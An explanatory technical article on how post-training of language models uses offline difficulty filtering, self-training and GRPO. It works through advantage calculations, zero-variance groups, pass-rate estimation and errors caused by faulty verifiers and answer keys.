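# Offline filtering and self-training in language model post-training: choosing examples before training, and what happens as the model changes

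## Post-training with checked answers, and where filtering enters

After a language model has learned to predict text from an enormous corpus, developers train it further to make it useful, a phase called post-training. Part of this phase uses tasks whose answers a program can check, mainly math problems and programming exercises. Developers often use offline filtering, which discards the tasks the model always solves and those it never solves before training begins. Self-training filters the model's own answers to the tasks and trains the model on those that pass the check. Both methods choose data based on what the model can do at the time, but training then changes the model. Whether the data is still a good choice after that change is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how the training method uses its examples.

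### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference fine-tuning uses judgments about which of two answers people prefer. It has no right or wrong answers to count, so it plays little part in what follows.

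Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs of a task and a chosen answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the chosen answer more probable, given the task and the tokens before it. Formally, it minimizes the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The sum excludes the task's tokens because the aim is to improve the model's answers, not its predictions of users' questions. The procedure has no way to mark an answer as wrong, so the model learns to imitate whatever answers the set contains, and the quality of the result depends on who or what chose them.

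Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires a task and a way to check attempts, but no example solution to imitate. The model writes its own attempts, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The checker extracts the number the model put in a marked box and compares it with 77. For a programming task, the checker runs the model's code on inputs with known outputs. A Fibonacci function, for example, has to return 55 for the input 10. This kind of check covers only the result, so a solution with an error in the middle passes if its final answer is 77.

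According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning usually makes one or two passes over its data, while reinforcement learning can make hundreds or thousands over a small set. The open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning and about ten thousand tasks for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model may therefore attempt the same task on many passes, having changed somewhat between them.

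### Prompt, policy, rollout, verifier, pass rate

A *prompt* is a task given to the model, here usually one with a checkable answer. The *policy* is the language model under training, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Every update to the parameters produces a slightly different policy. A *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the policy, including any reasoning written before the final result. Lambert calls this a "completion". The *verifier* is the program or model that marks a rollout right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0).

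The *pass rate* is the probability that a given policy answers a given prompt correctly. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, write it as an expected reward:

p(x) = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from the policy's answers to x

Here x is the prompt, y is a rollout and r is the verifier's mark. The pass rate depends on both the prompt and the policy, so the same problem can have a pass rate of 0.1 for one model and 0.9 for another, or for the same model a week later. Developers estimate it as the share of sampled rollouts that pass, so a prompt with eight successes in eight attempts may well have a true pass rate below 1.

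### One step of GRPO

Most of the experiments on filtering use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, compared each answer's reward with the prediction of a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO drops that network and instead samples several rollouts for the same prompt, using their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question, but groups of 8 or 16 are common now. For one prompt and a group of eight, a step runs as follows.

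1. The current policy writes eight rollouts.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program computes the mean and the standard deviation of the eight rewards.
4. Each rollout i receives an *advantage*, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation. Every token in the rollout gets this same number.
5. The optimizer raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

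Suppose three of the eight are correct. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so the mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8, or about 0.484. A correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and an incorrect one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight inside the standard deviation, as PyTorch does by default, gets +1.21 and −0.72.) The step averages over the group, so it moves the policy toward each correct rollout with weight 1.29/8 = 0.161 and away from each incorrect one with weight 0.097. The weights on the three correct rollouts add up to 0.484, as do the weights on the five incorrect ones. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that both totals equal the standard deviation for every mix of right and wrong.

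Now suppose all eight rollouts are correct. Every reward equals the mean of 1, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula as written divides zero by zero. Programs avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator. Lambert's example code adds 0.0001, which makes each advantage 0/0.0001 = 0. Because every advantage is 0, the reward does not change the policy. The same happens when all eight rollouts fail, except that the mean is 0. A group whose rollouts all receive the same reward is called a *zero-variance group*, and generating one takes as much compute as generating any other group.

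GRPO also clips updates and penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, but neither changes this result. Clipping stops a token's probability from moving much further once it has changed by a set proportion, often about 20 percent, since the policy generated the rollouts. It has no effect when the optimizer takes only one step per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*. The penalty can still move the policy on a zero-variance group, even though the reward has no effect there. Lambert reports that many recent recipes have removed the penalty.

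Some versions of the method leave out the standard deviation and use the reward minus the mean, as *Learning-Zone Energy* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) does, but a group with equal rewards still gets zero. With three correct out of eight, each correct answer gets +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375. With eight out of eight, every answer gets 0. How often a whole group ties depends on the kind of reward. *DeepSeekMath* scored its rollouts with a trained reward model that could give two correct answers different marks, so exact ties across a group should have been rare. They are routine with a verifier that returns only 1 or 0.

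### Four practices that are easy to confuse

This arithmetic is a reason for developers to keep unanimous prompts out of GRPO, and they can try to do so in more than one way. For example, a starting policy might solve four prompts with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.625 and 1, and write eight rollouts for each.

| Practice | What it selects | When | The four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline filtering | Prompts | Once, before training | Drops those at 0 and 1; trains on the other two to the end |
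| Filtering answers in self-training | Rollouts | After each round of sampling | Keeps about 0, 2, 5 and 8 rollouts respectively |
| Ordering from easy to hard | The sequence of a fixed set | Once, before training | Keeps all four, starting with the one at 1 |
| Adaptive selection | Prompts | Repeatedly, during training | Begins with the middle two; takes up or drops prompts as the policy changes |

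**Offline filtering** gives each prompt a *difficulty label*, usually an estimated pass rate, and removes prompts whose labels fall outside a chosen range. In the common form that Lambert describes, the starting model generates perhaps 16 rollouts for each prompt, and the developers keep the prompts it solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. The model then trains on this fixed list of prompts with standard GRPO, generating new rollouts at every step.

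**Filtering answers in self-training** selects the rollouts that the model then learns to imitate through supervised fine-tuning. A prompt that the policy never solves drops out automatically because none of its answers pass. A prompt that the policy always solves keeps all its answers. In the table, it supplies 8 of the roughly 15 rollouts in the training set, while in GRPO the same eight rollouts would have had no effect. Cui and colleagues group offline filtering and self-training as methods that can remove obviously uninformative examples before optimization begins. That is right for impossible prompts, but self-training needs an extra rule, such as a cap on the number of answers per prompt, to handle prompts the model has already mastered.

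**Ordering** means ranking the prompts by difficulty before training and presenting the easy ones first. It need not remove any prompts. Bae and colleagues call this offline scheduling and combine it with a filter in their experiments. The schedule stays the same whether the model improves faster or slower than expected.

The idea behind all of these practices is older than language models. Cui and colleagues trace it to early work on curriculum learning and self-paced learning, which found that organizing examples by difficulty can make training more efficient. Bae and colleagues trace it further back, to the "zone of proximal development" in educational psychology, and draw the more specific claim that people learn most efficiently from tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for them.

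**Adaptive selection** repeatedly measures the current policy and uses the results to choose examples. In the version that Bae and colleagues study, the policy writes a group of rollouts for each prompt, and the prompt enters the batch only if the share of correct rollouts lies between two thresholds, for example 0.25 and 0.75. Sampling continues until the batch is full. If the policy begins to solve the prompt that started at 0, that prompt can enter the batch. Once the policy always solves the prompt that started at 0.625, that prompt is excluded. The policy must therefore also write rollouts for prompts that never enter the batch. Lambert groups this kind of filtering with difficulty schedules built in advance, since both determine what the model sees at each point in training. Unlike adaptive selection, though, a schedule built in advance relies on old labels.

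A developer can combine these practices. Lambert presents per-batch filtering as a complement to an offline filter, and a model may go through self-training before reinforcement learning.

### Offline reinforcement learning is something else

The word "offline" is ambiguous here because it also names a way of training. *GIST* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes offline reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as training on a fixed pool of responses that a verifier has already checked. In its set-up, the initial policy writes 32 responses to each prompt, 16 of them at a lower sampling temperature, which makes the output less random. Training then uses four correct and four incorrect responses per prompt, with no new responses added.

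Offline filtering followed by GRPO is therefore online reinforcement learning on a list of prompts fixed beforehand. A method can also be offline in both senses. *GIST* trains offline, and it excludes any prompt that doesn't supply the required four correct and four incorrect responses, which amounts to an offline filter on prompts. *DeepSeekMath* calls sampling offline when the answers come from the initial fine-tuned model and online when they come from the current policy. By that usage, a single round of self-training is offline, and self-training becomes online when the answers come from the policy as it trains.

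## What makes an example uninformative

A prompt can keep producing zero-variance groups, which give GRPO no reward signal, for three reasons. The policy may have *mastered* the prompt, solving it nearly every time. The prompt may be *out of reach for now*, meaning the task is sound but the policy almost never solves it. Or the prompt may be *broken*, because its answer key is wrong, its wording permits several answers, or its verifier rejects correct answers.

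A developer would want to handle these cases differently. More attempts at a mastered prompt mostly waste compute. Deleting a prompt that is out of reach today may remove one that would be among the most useful in the set once the policy improves. A broken prompt needs repair or removal. But rewards alone can't separate hard prompts from broken ones, because a difficult problem and a problem with a wrong answer key can both produce eight zeros.

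### How often a group carries a signal

Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability p and writes G independent rollouts. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Every other outcome is a mix of right and wrong, so the chance that the group carries a reward signal is

P(signal) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
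|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The chance of a mixed group, one with both correct and incorrect answers, changes little at middling pass rates and falls steeply near 0 and 1. A prompt that the policy solves three times in four gives a mixed group almost as often as one it solves half the time. Even at a pass rate of 0.9, more than half of groups of eight are mixed and so provide a training signal. How informative a prompt is is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on the group size as well as the prompt and the policy.

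A larger group is more likely to include a rare outcome, but it takes more compute. At a pass rate of 0.01, one group of 64 rollouts has a 47 percent chance of being mixed. Splitting the same 64 rollouts into eight groups of eight would yield 0.62 mixed groups on average.

Zero-variance groups are common. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, trained two Qwen3 models on math problems and found that such groups made up roughly 30 to 99 percent of each batch. The 8-billion-parameter model started near the top of that range because it could solve only about 2 percent of the problems in a batch. The 1.7-billion-parameter model produced more and more zero-variance groups as it mastered its easier training set.

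### How the advantage formula weighs easy and hard prompts

How much a mixed group moves the policy depends on how the training program computes advantages. Let q be the share of correct rollouts in the group. Standard GRPO gives the correct rollouts a total weight of √(q(1 − q)), which is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the program doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the total is q(1 − q).

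In a group of eight with a single success, the total is 0.331 with division by the standard deviation and 0.109 without it. For an evenly split group, the totals are 0.5 and 0.25. The group with one success has 66 percent of the even group's weight in standard GRPO, but only 44 percent without the division. The division shifts weight from the middle of the difficulty range toward the easy and hard ends equally.

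Another rule, dividing by the group's mean reward, favors only hard prompts. The total weight becomes 1 − q, which is 0.875 for one success in eight and 0.125 for seven. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, took this rule from earlier work because it gives a stronger signal on harder prompts, and used it in most stages of reinforcement learning for a small reasoning model. The rule also changes the training goal from the expected reward to an approximation of the likelihood of a correct answer.

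The next table shows the average of these weights over the groups of eight a prompt would produce, counting unanimous groups as zero. Each column is scaled so that its value at p = 0.5 is 1.

| Pass rate p | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation | Divided by mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
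| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation makes only a modest difference to a prompt's weight, because a group whose responses all get the same reward has zero advantages with or without the division. The difference grows with group size. In a very large group, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.99 would have 20 percent of the weight of a prompt at 0.5 with the division, and 4 percent without it. Dividing by the mean reward matters more, because it moves the pass rate with the largest weight from 0.5 to about 0.26.

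### Is a pass rate of one half best?

Prompts in the middle of the range are a sensible default because they seldom waste a group. Several researchers go further and argue that prompts near p = 0.5 are the best to train on in general, but the arguments for one half in particular are weaker than they appear.

Bae and colleagues compare the initial policy with the optimal policy for a prompt, where "optimal" means the best trade-off between reward and a penalty of strength β for drifting from the start. They measure the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Their proposition is that

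D ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The right-hand side is largest at p = 0.5, and they conclude that prompts of intermediate difficulty leave the most to learn. Their proof also contains an exact expression:

D = log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

At β = 1 and p = 0.5, the exact divergence is log(1.859) − 0.5 = 0.120, which is less than the proposition's supposed minimum of 0.125. A different β would not resolve the conflict, because Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, shows that D can never exceed 1/(8β²), which is exactly the minimum the proposition gives at p = 0.5.

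The error comes from the last step of the proof, which expands the expression in powers of 1/β and drops the higher-order terms. The result is a good approximation when β is large enough for the penalty to keep the optimal policy close to the initial one, but it is not a lower bound. At β = 0.1, where the penalty is weak, the formula gives a lower bound of 12.5 at p = 0.5, but the true divergence there is only 4.3. The true divergence also peaks near p = 0.1, at 6.7, while the formula peaks at p = 0.5. In their abstract, published in March 2026 in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference, Bae and colleagues still present the variance of success as a lower bound on the expected improvement.

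The divergence D measures how far the optimal policy is from the initial one, but a developer also wants to know how quickly training could get there. The final gain in reward doesn't measure that either. At β = 0.1, the pass rate rises most for a prompt that starts at 0.7 percent, which the optimal policy solves 99.3 percent of the time. But with eight rollouts per prompt, the initial policy would usually fail all of them, and GRPO would get no learning signal.

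Cui and colleagues look at the training step itself. GRPO estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters, from n sampled rollouts, so the estimate varies from one sample to the next. Their theorem states that, for a given prompt,

variance ≈ p(1 − p)·S / n

where S is the average squared length of the gradient of a rollout's log-probability. The variance peaks at p = 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1. To derive it, they write one rollout's contribution as (r − p)·s, where r is the reward and s is the gradient of its log-probability. The average of (r − p)² is p(1 − p). If s is about equally long for right and wrong answers, the average squared contribution is p(1 − p)·S. The variance is this number minus the squared length of the average contribution, ‖∇p‖², all divided by n. They then drop ‖∇p‖² on the assumption that it is comparatively small.

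The dropped term measures improvement. The vector ∇p points in the direction in which the pass rate rises fastest, and a gradient step with a small step size η raises the pass rate by about η‖∇p‖². The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around ∇p. For example, if a verifier ignores the answer and flips a fair coin, every prompt has a pass rate of 0.5 and the variance is at its maximum, but no change to the policy can raise the pass rate, so ∇p is zero.

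A better argument for the middle starts from a different identity, ∇p = p(1 − p)·(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of s over correct and incorrect rollouts. If μ₁ − μ₀ were equally large for every prompt, the improvement from a small step would also peak at p = 1/2. That assumption is hard to justify, because a rare correct solution to a hard problem may differ more from the policy's usual attempts than a correct solution to a routine problem differs from another attempt at it. Higher scores on the training prompts are also valuable mainly if the improvement carries over to new problems, which neither theorem covers.

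The result of Cui and colleagues also depends on their version of the advantage, which is not divided by the standard deviation. With that division, the average squared advantage in any mixed group is exactly 1. The factor p(1 − p) then cancels, and under the same approximations the variance is nearly constant for middle values of p.

For one stage of training, Washbourne and colleagues used puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty and set each one so that the model solved half its puzzles, because Fisher information is greatest there. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation reveals an unknown quantity. In the logistic model they borrow from educational testing, a question reveals the most about a student's ability when the student has an even chance of answering it correctly. This is a good reason to use such questions in an exam, but it doesn't follow that students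 learn the most from them. The paper's own advantage formula, with groups of 16, has its largest average weight at a pass rate of about 0.17 rather than one half.

The experiments that accompany the two theorems favor prompts of medium difficulty, and this evidence doesn't depend on the proofs. The mathematics supports a weaker claim, that prompts with pass rates very close to 0 or 1 rarely give GRPO a training signal.

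### Learning from unanimous groups

When all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, the group provides no training signal because of how GRPO computes advantages. Le and colleagues argue against discarding these zero-variance groups, since training should still reinforce eight correct rollouts and discourage eight wrong ones. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups unchanged and gives rollouts in zero-variance groups nonzero advantages.

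The replacement depends on the entropy of each token. Entropy is high where the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and close to zero where it is nearly certain. If H_t is the entropy at token t and H_max is the highest entropy in the same rollout, the advantage of the token is

- α·H_t when every rollout is correct
- −α·(H_max − H_t) when every rollout is wrong

The constant α sets the strength of the update. With α = 0.1 and a rollout of three tokens whose entropies are 0.1, 0.5 and 2, the advantages are +0.01, +0.05 and +0.2 in an all-correct group, and −0.19, −0.15 and 0 in an all-wrong group. The idea is that high-entropy tokens are often where a line of reasoning branches. RL-ZVP reinforces those tokens most when the answer is right and penalizes them least when it is wrong, so that the policy can explore the same branches again.

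Le and colleagues report that RL-ZVP raised average accuracy across six math benchmarks over GRPO by 2.84 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.15 points for the 8-billion one. The largest gain was 8.61 points, for the bigger model on a set of olympiad problems. RL-ZVP needed no extra sampling because it used the unanimous rollouts that GRPO generates but discards.

Le and colleagues also compared RL-ZVP with two methods that remove zero-variance prompts during training. With a similar or somewhat larger number of rollouts, those methods scored 19 points lower on average for the bigger model. This gap is weak evidence of the value of unanimous groups, because the filtering methods used so many rollouts looking for mixed groups that they completed only 32 gradient steps, against 1,056 for RL-ZVP. When they were given the same number of steps, which took four to five times as many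 rollouts, RL-ZVP still led by 5.5 points for the bigger model and 1 point for the smaller one.

Their ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, make the result look more fragile. On three benchmarks, the smaller model scored 46.79 with GRPO and 49.90 with the full method. When they replaced the entropy weights with a plain +1 or −1, it scored 46.88, so rewarding unanimous success and punishing unanimous failure added almost nothing by itself. The gain depended on how the method distributed the update among tokens. It also depended on α, with scores of 46.78 at α = 0.05 and 45.81 at α = 0.3, no better than GRPO. About 70 percent of the gain on these benchmarks came from a contest set of 40 problems, where the improvement was between two and three problems.

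A later paper, *Beyond Entropy* (2026), has the same goal but replaces entropy with a measure of disagreement designed to track whether each token is likely to be correct. It reports an experiment that trained only on rollouts from unanimous groups. The method outperformed RL-ZVP by 3.2 percent on average. Like the ablation by Le and colleagues, this result suggests that the choice of token-level signal matters a great deal.

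Other methods change how the policy samples or draw on a stronger model. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature for each prompt according to its history. A higher temperature makes the policy's choices more random, so a prompt that always gave the same result may begin to give mixed ones. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several methods for groups in which every rollout fails. One of them, LENS, penalizes a wrong answer more heavily when the policy was confident in it. Another, ReLIFT, alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions to the hardest questions, so a prompt with eight failures can still be a good training example even though it gives GRPO no reward signal.

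### Broken prompts and faulty verifiers

All of these methods assume that the rewards are correct. If the answer key is wrong, they may discourage eight correct solutions that were marked as failures. The risk depends on the share of always-failed prompts that are broken, which can be much higher than in the dataset as a whole.

Suppose 5 percent of the prompts in a set are broken in a way that makes every rollout fail, and the policy fails all eight attempts on 20 percent of the sound prompts. Out of 1,000 prompts, the policy fails all eight attempts on the 50 broken ones and on 190 of the 950 sound ones. So 50 of these 240 prompts, or about 21 percent, are broken.

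The share of broken prompts among those the policy always fails rises as the policy improves, because it gradually learns to solve the hard but sound ones. If a stronger policy fails all eight attempts on only 5 percent of the sound prompts, about 48 of them remain alongside the 50 broken ones, and a prompt with eight failures is slightly more likely to be broken than sound.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found a share in this range when it audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software-repair tasks that automated tests check. Tasks that the model never solved were more likely than not to have a test that rejects correct fixes. The raters looked for these flaws without seeing the pass rates, and their judgments predicted the results of training. Never-solved tasks that they flagged still earned an average reward of only 0.8 percent, while those that passed the audit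 reached 7.6 percent in a run on the cleaned data. The audit could thus separate broken tasks from those that were only too hard for the model, which a pass rate of zero could not do.

Math verifiers also err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that at least 99 percent of the math answers accepted by rule-based checkers are correct. But the checkers accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers on average, and only 35 to 58 percent on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 percent were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Mistakes in answer keys also affect 11 percent of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark.

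The same error rate can distort difficulty in opposite ways. A checker that accepts 90 percent of correct answers overall might reject every correct answer to one prompt in ten, perhaps because the answer key uses a notation that the policy never writes. Those prompts will look out of reach even if the policy has mastered them. Or the checker might reject one correct answer in ten on every prompt. A mastered prompt then has a measured pass rate of 0.9, and by the formula above, 57 percent of its groups of eight seem to carry a signal. In each of those groups, GRPO pushes the policy away from at least one correct answer.

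To find such errors without relying on human judgment, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a reference answer in ways that preserve its mathematical meaning, so any verifier that rejects the rewritten answer is definitely wrong. The results depend heavily on the verifier's settings. *Checking the Checkers* cites a comparison in which four verifier configurations accepted anywhere from 53.8 to 95.2 percent of the same equivalent answers. Changing the configuration could therefore make a prompt that seemed impossible seem easy, even if the policy stayed the same.

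Even many failed attempts don't prove that a problem is too hard for a model, because the verifier may be at fault. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) presents a benchmark of problems that base models fail even with 1,024 attempts. Building it required ruling out failures caused by the verifier, and the paper describes seven ways in which common training and evaluation software can mark a correct answer wrong.

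A stronger model can help distinguish wrong answer keys from hard questions, but not completely. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and math questions, found wrong answer keys in its training data. It had a larger model attempt each question and accepted the key if a judge model found that the answers matched. One attempt confirmed about 80 percent of the questions, and four more attempts on the rest confirmed another 8 percent. The remaining 12 percent could have wrong keys or be too hard for the larger model, so dropping them all will lose some sound but difficult questions.

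Filtering by pass rate removes prompts that always fail, whatever the cause, but keeps flawed prompts that sometimes succeed. In the SWE-Gym study, such a filter cut the share of groups with no successes from 20.7 to 8.3 percent, but sometimes-solved tasks with faulty tests stayed in the training set. These tasks do more damage than tasks that always fail, because their mixed rewards produce an update. For 20 of the tasks, the study could disable all the faulty checks and rerun the tests on rollouts that had received no reward, and 30 percent of those rollouts passed. Of the 49 mixed groups from these tasks, 26 contained at least one such rollout, so in more than half of them GRPO had been lowering the probability of a fix that passed without the faulty checks.

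## How difficulty is measured, and how far the labels can be trusted

A difficulty label is an estimate even when the answer key is correct and the verifier is reliable, because nobody can observe a pass rate directly. Developers either sample rollouts and count the successes or use a substitute that takes less compute.

### Counting successes

The standard method is to sample k rollouts per prompt from a chosen model and apply a threshold to the share that pass. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses eight rollouts and calls a prompt hard if none pass, easy if all pass, and medium otherwise. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, sampled 16 rollouts from each of two models. They used the weaker model to find prompts that were too easy and the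 stronger one to find prompts that were probably broken.

A pass rate estimated from k rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the true pass rate. At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.125 with 16. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

Errors in estimated pass rates matter most near 0 and 1, because filters remove prompts with those estimates. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.1 fails all of 8 rollouts 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸) and all of 16 rollouts 19 percent of the time (0.9¹⁶). In GRPO training with groups of eight, however, the same prompt would produce a mix of correct and incorrect answers 57 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, eight failures in eight rollouts are compatible with any pass rate up to about 0.31, and sixteen failures in sixteen rollouts with any up to about 0.17.

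Errors in both pass-rate estimates affect any comparison between them. Cheng and colleagues also discarded every prompt that the weaker model solved more often than the stronger one, because they found that such prompts often had wrong answer keys. But this rule would sometimes discard a prompt with a correct key by chance. If the true pass rates were 0.5 for the weaker model and 0.6 for the stronger, with 16 rollouts each, this would happen about 23 percent of the time.

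### Why thresholds pick up borderline prompts

Suppose a developer wants to label as hard every prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 or less. The cutoff has to be a whole number of successes, which means none out of 8 attempts, at most 1 out of 16, or at most 12 out of 128. The table shows how often each rule would label a prompt as hard.

| True pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
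| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.14 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | less than 0.01 |

A prompt whose true pass rate is exactly at the threshold gets a nearly random label, however many rollouts the developer samples. More rollouts narrow the range of pass rates around the threshold for which the label is in doubt.

The number of wrong labels therefore depends on how many prompts have pass rates near the threshold. If a dataset has 100 prompts with a pass rate of 0.05 and 300 with a pass rate of 0.2, the 8-rollout rule labels about 66 of the first group and 50 of the second as hard. About 43 percent of the prompts labeled hard have pass rates above the threshold. With 128 rollouts, the rule would label 99 of the first group and almost none of the second as hard.

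### Token limits and sampling settings

A pass rate also depends on how the developer runs the model. Most set-ups limit the length of a rollout, and a rollout that reaches the limit before answering counts as a failure. A low limit can therefore make a prompt that needs a long solution look impossible.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tested whether the token limit affects which prompts are labeled hard. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the share of truncated rollouts from 9.6 to 3.2 percent, but the set of hard prompts changed no more than it did when they repeated the measurement with the same limit. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a short limit, however, 79 percent of rollouts contained no readable answer, and the threshold labeled 66 percent of the prompts as hard, mostly because of the token limit.

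Measured difficulty also depends on the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a question has a one-token answer, and at temperature 1 the model gives the right token a probability of 0.3 and a single wrong token 0.7. At temperature 0.6, the pass rate falls to 0.20, and the chance of eight failures in a row rises from 6 to 17 percent. If the model always picks the most likely token, the pass rate is 0. If the right token had the 0.7 probability instead, lower temperatures would make the prompt look easier than it is at temperature 1. A label is therefore most useful when the developer measures it with the settings that training will use.

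### Substitutes for the policy's own pass rate

Sampling many rollouts for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so developers often estimate difficulty in other ways. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, compared several substitutes while training a 1.5-billion-parameter math model. Their reference was the current policy's failure rate over eight fresh rollouts. Two such measurements of the same policy differed by about 0.17 on average, while every existing substitute differed from the reference by more than 0.25. Part of that error comes from noise in the reference, since even the true failure rates would differ from it by roughly 0.12.

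**Another model's pass rate.** *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) used a 3-billion-parameter model's pass rates to estimate how difficult 250 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, were for a 7-billion-parameter math model. The rank correlation between the two models' pass rates was 0.62, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the 76 problems most useful for GRPO, with pass rates between about 0.18 and 0.82, the correlation was 0.38. The smaller model's pass rates separated very easy problems from very hard ones but were much less reliable for ordering those in between.

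The smaller model also scored 21 of those 76 problems at exactly 0 or 1, so an offline filter that removed prompts with these scores would have discarded 28 percent of the most useful problems. In Sha and colleagues' method, the scores only set the initial ranking, which training results then revise, so a badly scored problem can still return. A larger scoring model made little difference to the share of zero-variance groups early in training.

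**Human grades.** Exam levels and contest ratings cost nothing to reuse, but they are at best a rough guide to what a model finds hard. In *RIDE* (2025), human ratings of competition math problems had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with language models' error rates. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and found that they were generally more accurate on puzzles with more correct human judgments. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. A human grade also stays the same whichever policy a developer trains.

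A developer can ask a language model to rate a problem's difficulty. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, had GPT-4o sort 1,825 programming problems into easy, medium and hard. It matched the source website's labels 37.75 percent of the time, while a conventional classifier trained on features of the problems matched 86 percent. In *QuantumBench* (2025), a version of GPT-5 rated physics questions as harder than human experts did and spread its ratings almost evenly over the three middle levels. Both studies compared the judge with human labels, which predict pass rates only weakly. Zhou and colleagues used the policy as the judge, compared its ratings with actual failure rates, and found that it systematically overrated the difficulty of easy prompts.

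**Entropy.** Another approach treats a prompt as hard when the policy's answers have high entropy. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, this also overrated the difficulty of easy prompts, possibly because a model can word a solution in many ways while consistently reaching the same result.

**Answer length.** Sha and colleagues found that longer answers were a sign of harder problems mainly because they showed when the model had hit its token limit. Among finished answers, length added little information about difficulty.

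**Predictions from the text.** A predictor can estimate a prompt's difficulty before the policy attempts it. One method that Zhou and colleagues tested converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measures the policy's failure rate on each prompt in a small reference set. Its estimate for a new prompt is a weighted average of these failure rates, with more weight on similar prompts. This was more accurate than the judge, though its error exceeded 0.25. Prediction is attractive mainly because it can reduce the number of rollouts. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that a small predictor achieved results comparable to a method that samples and discards zero-variance groups, with 31 to 34 percent of the rollouts.

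A predictor can also use the model's internal activations. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes, which predict difficulty from a weighted sum of activations, on 60 models. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty scores based on human results and 0.58 with scores based on language models' results. They conclude that models represent human difficulty better. But the human scores covered contest problems and the model scores covered grade-school word problems, so the difference in problems could explain the gap. The model scores also combined results from many models, so the experiment didn't test whether a model's activations can predict its own pass rate.

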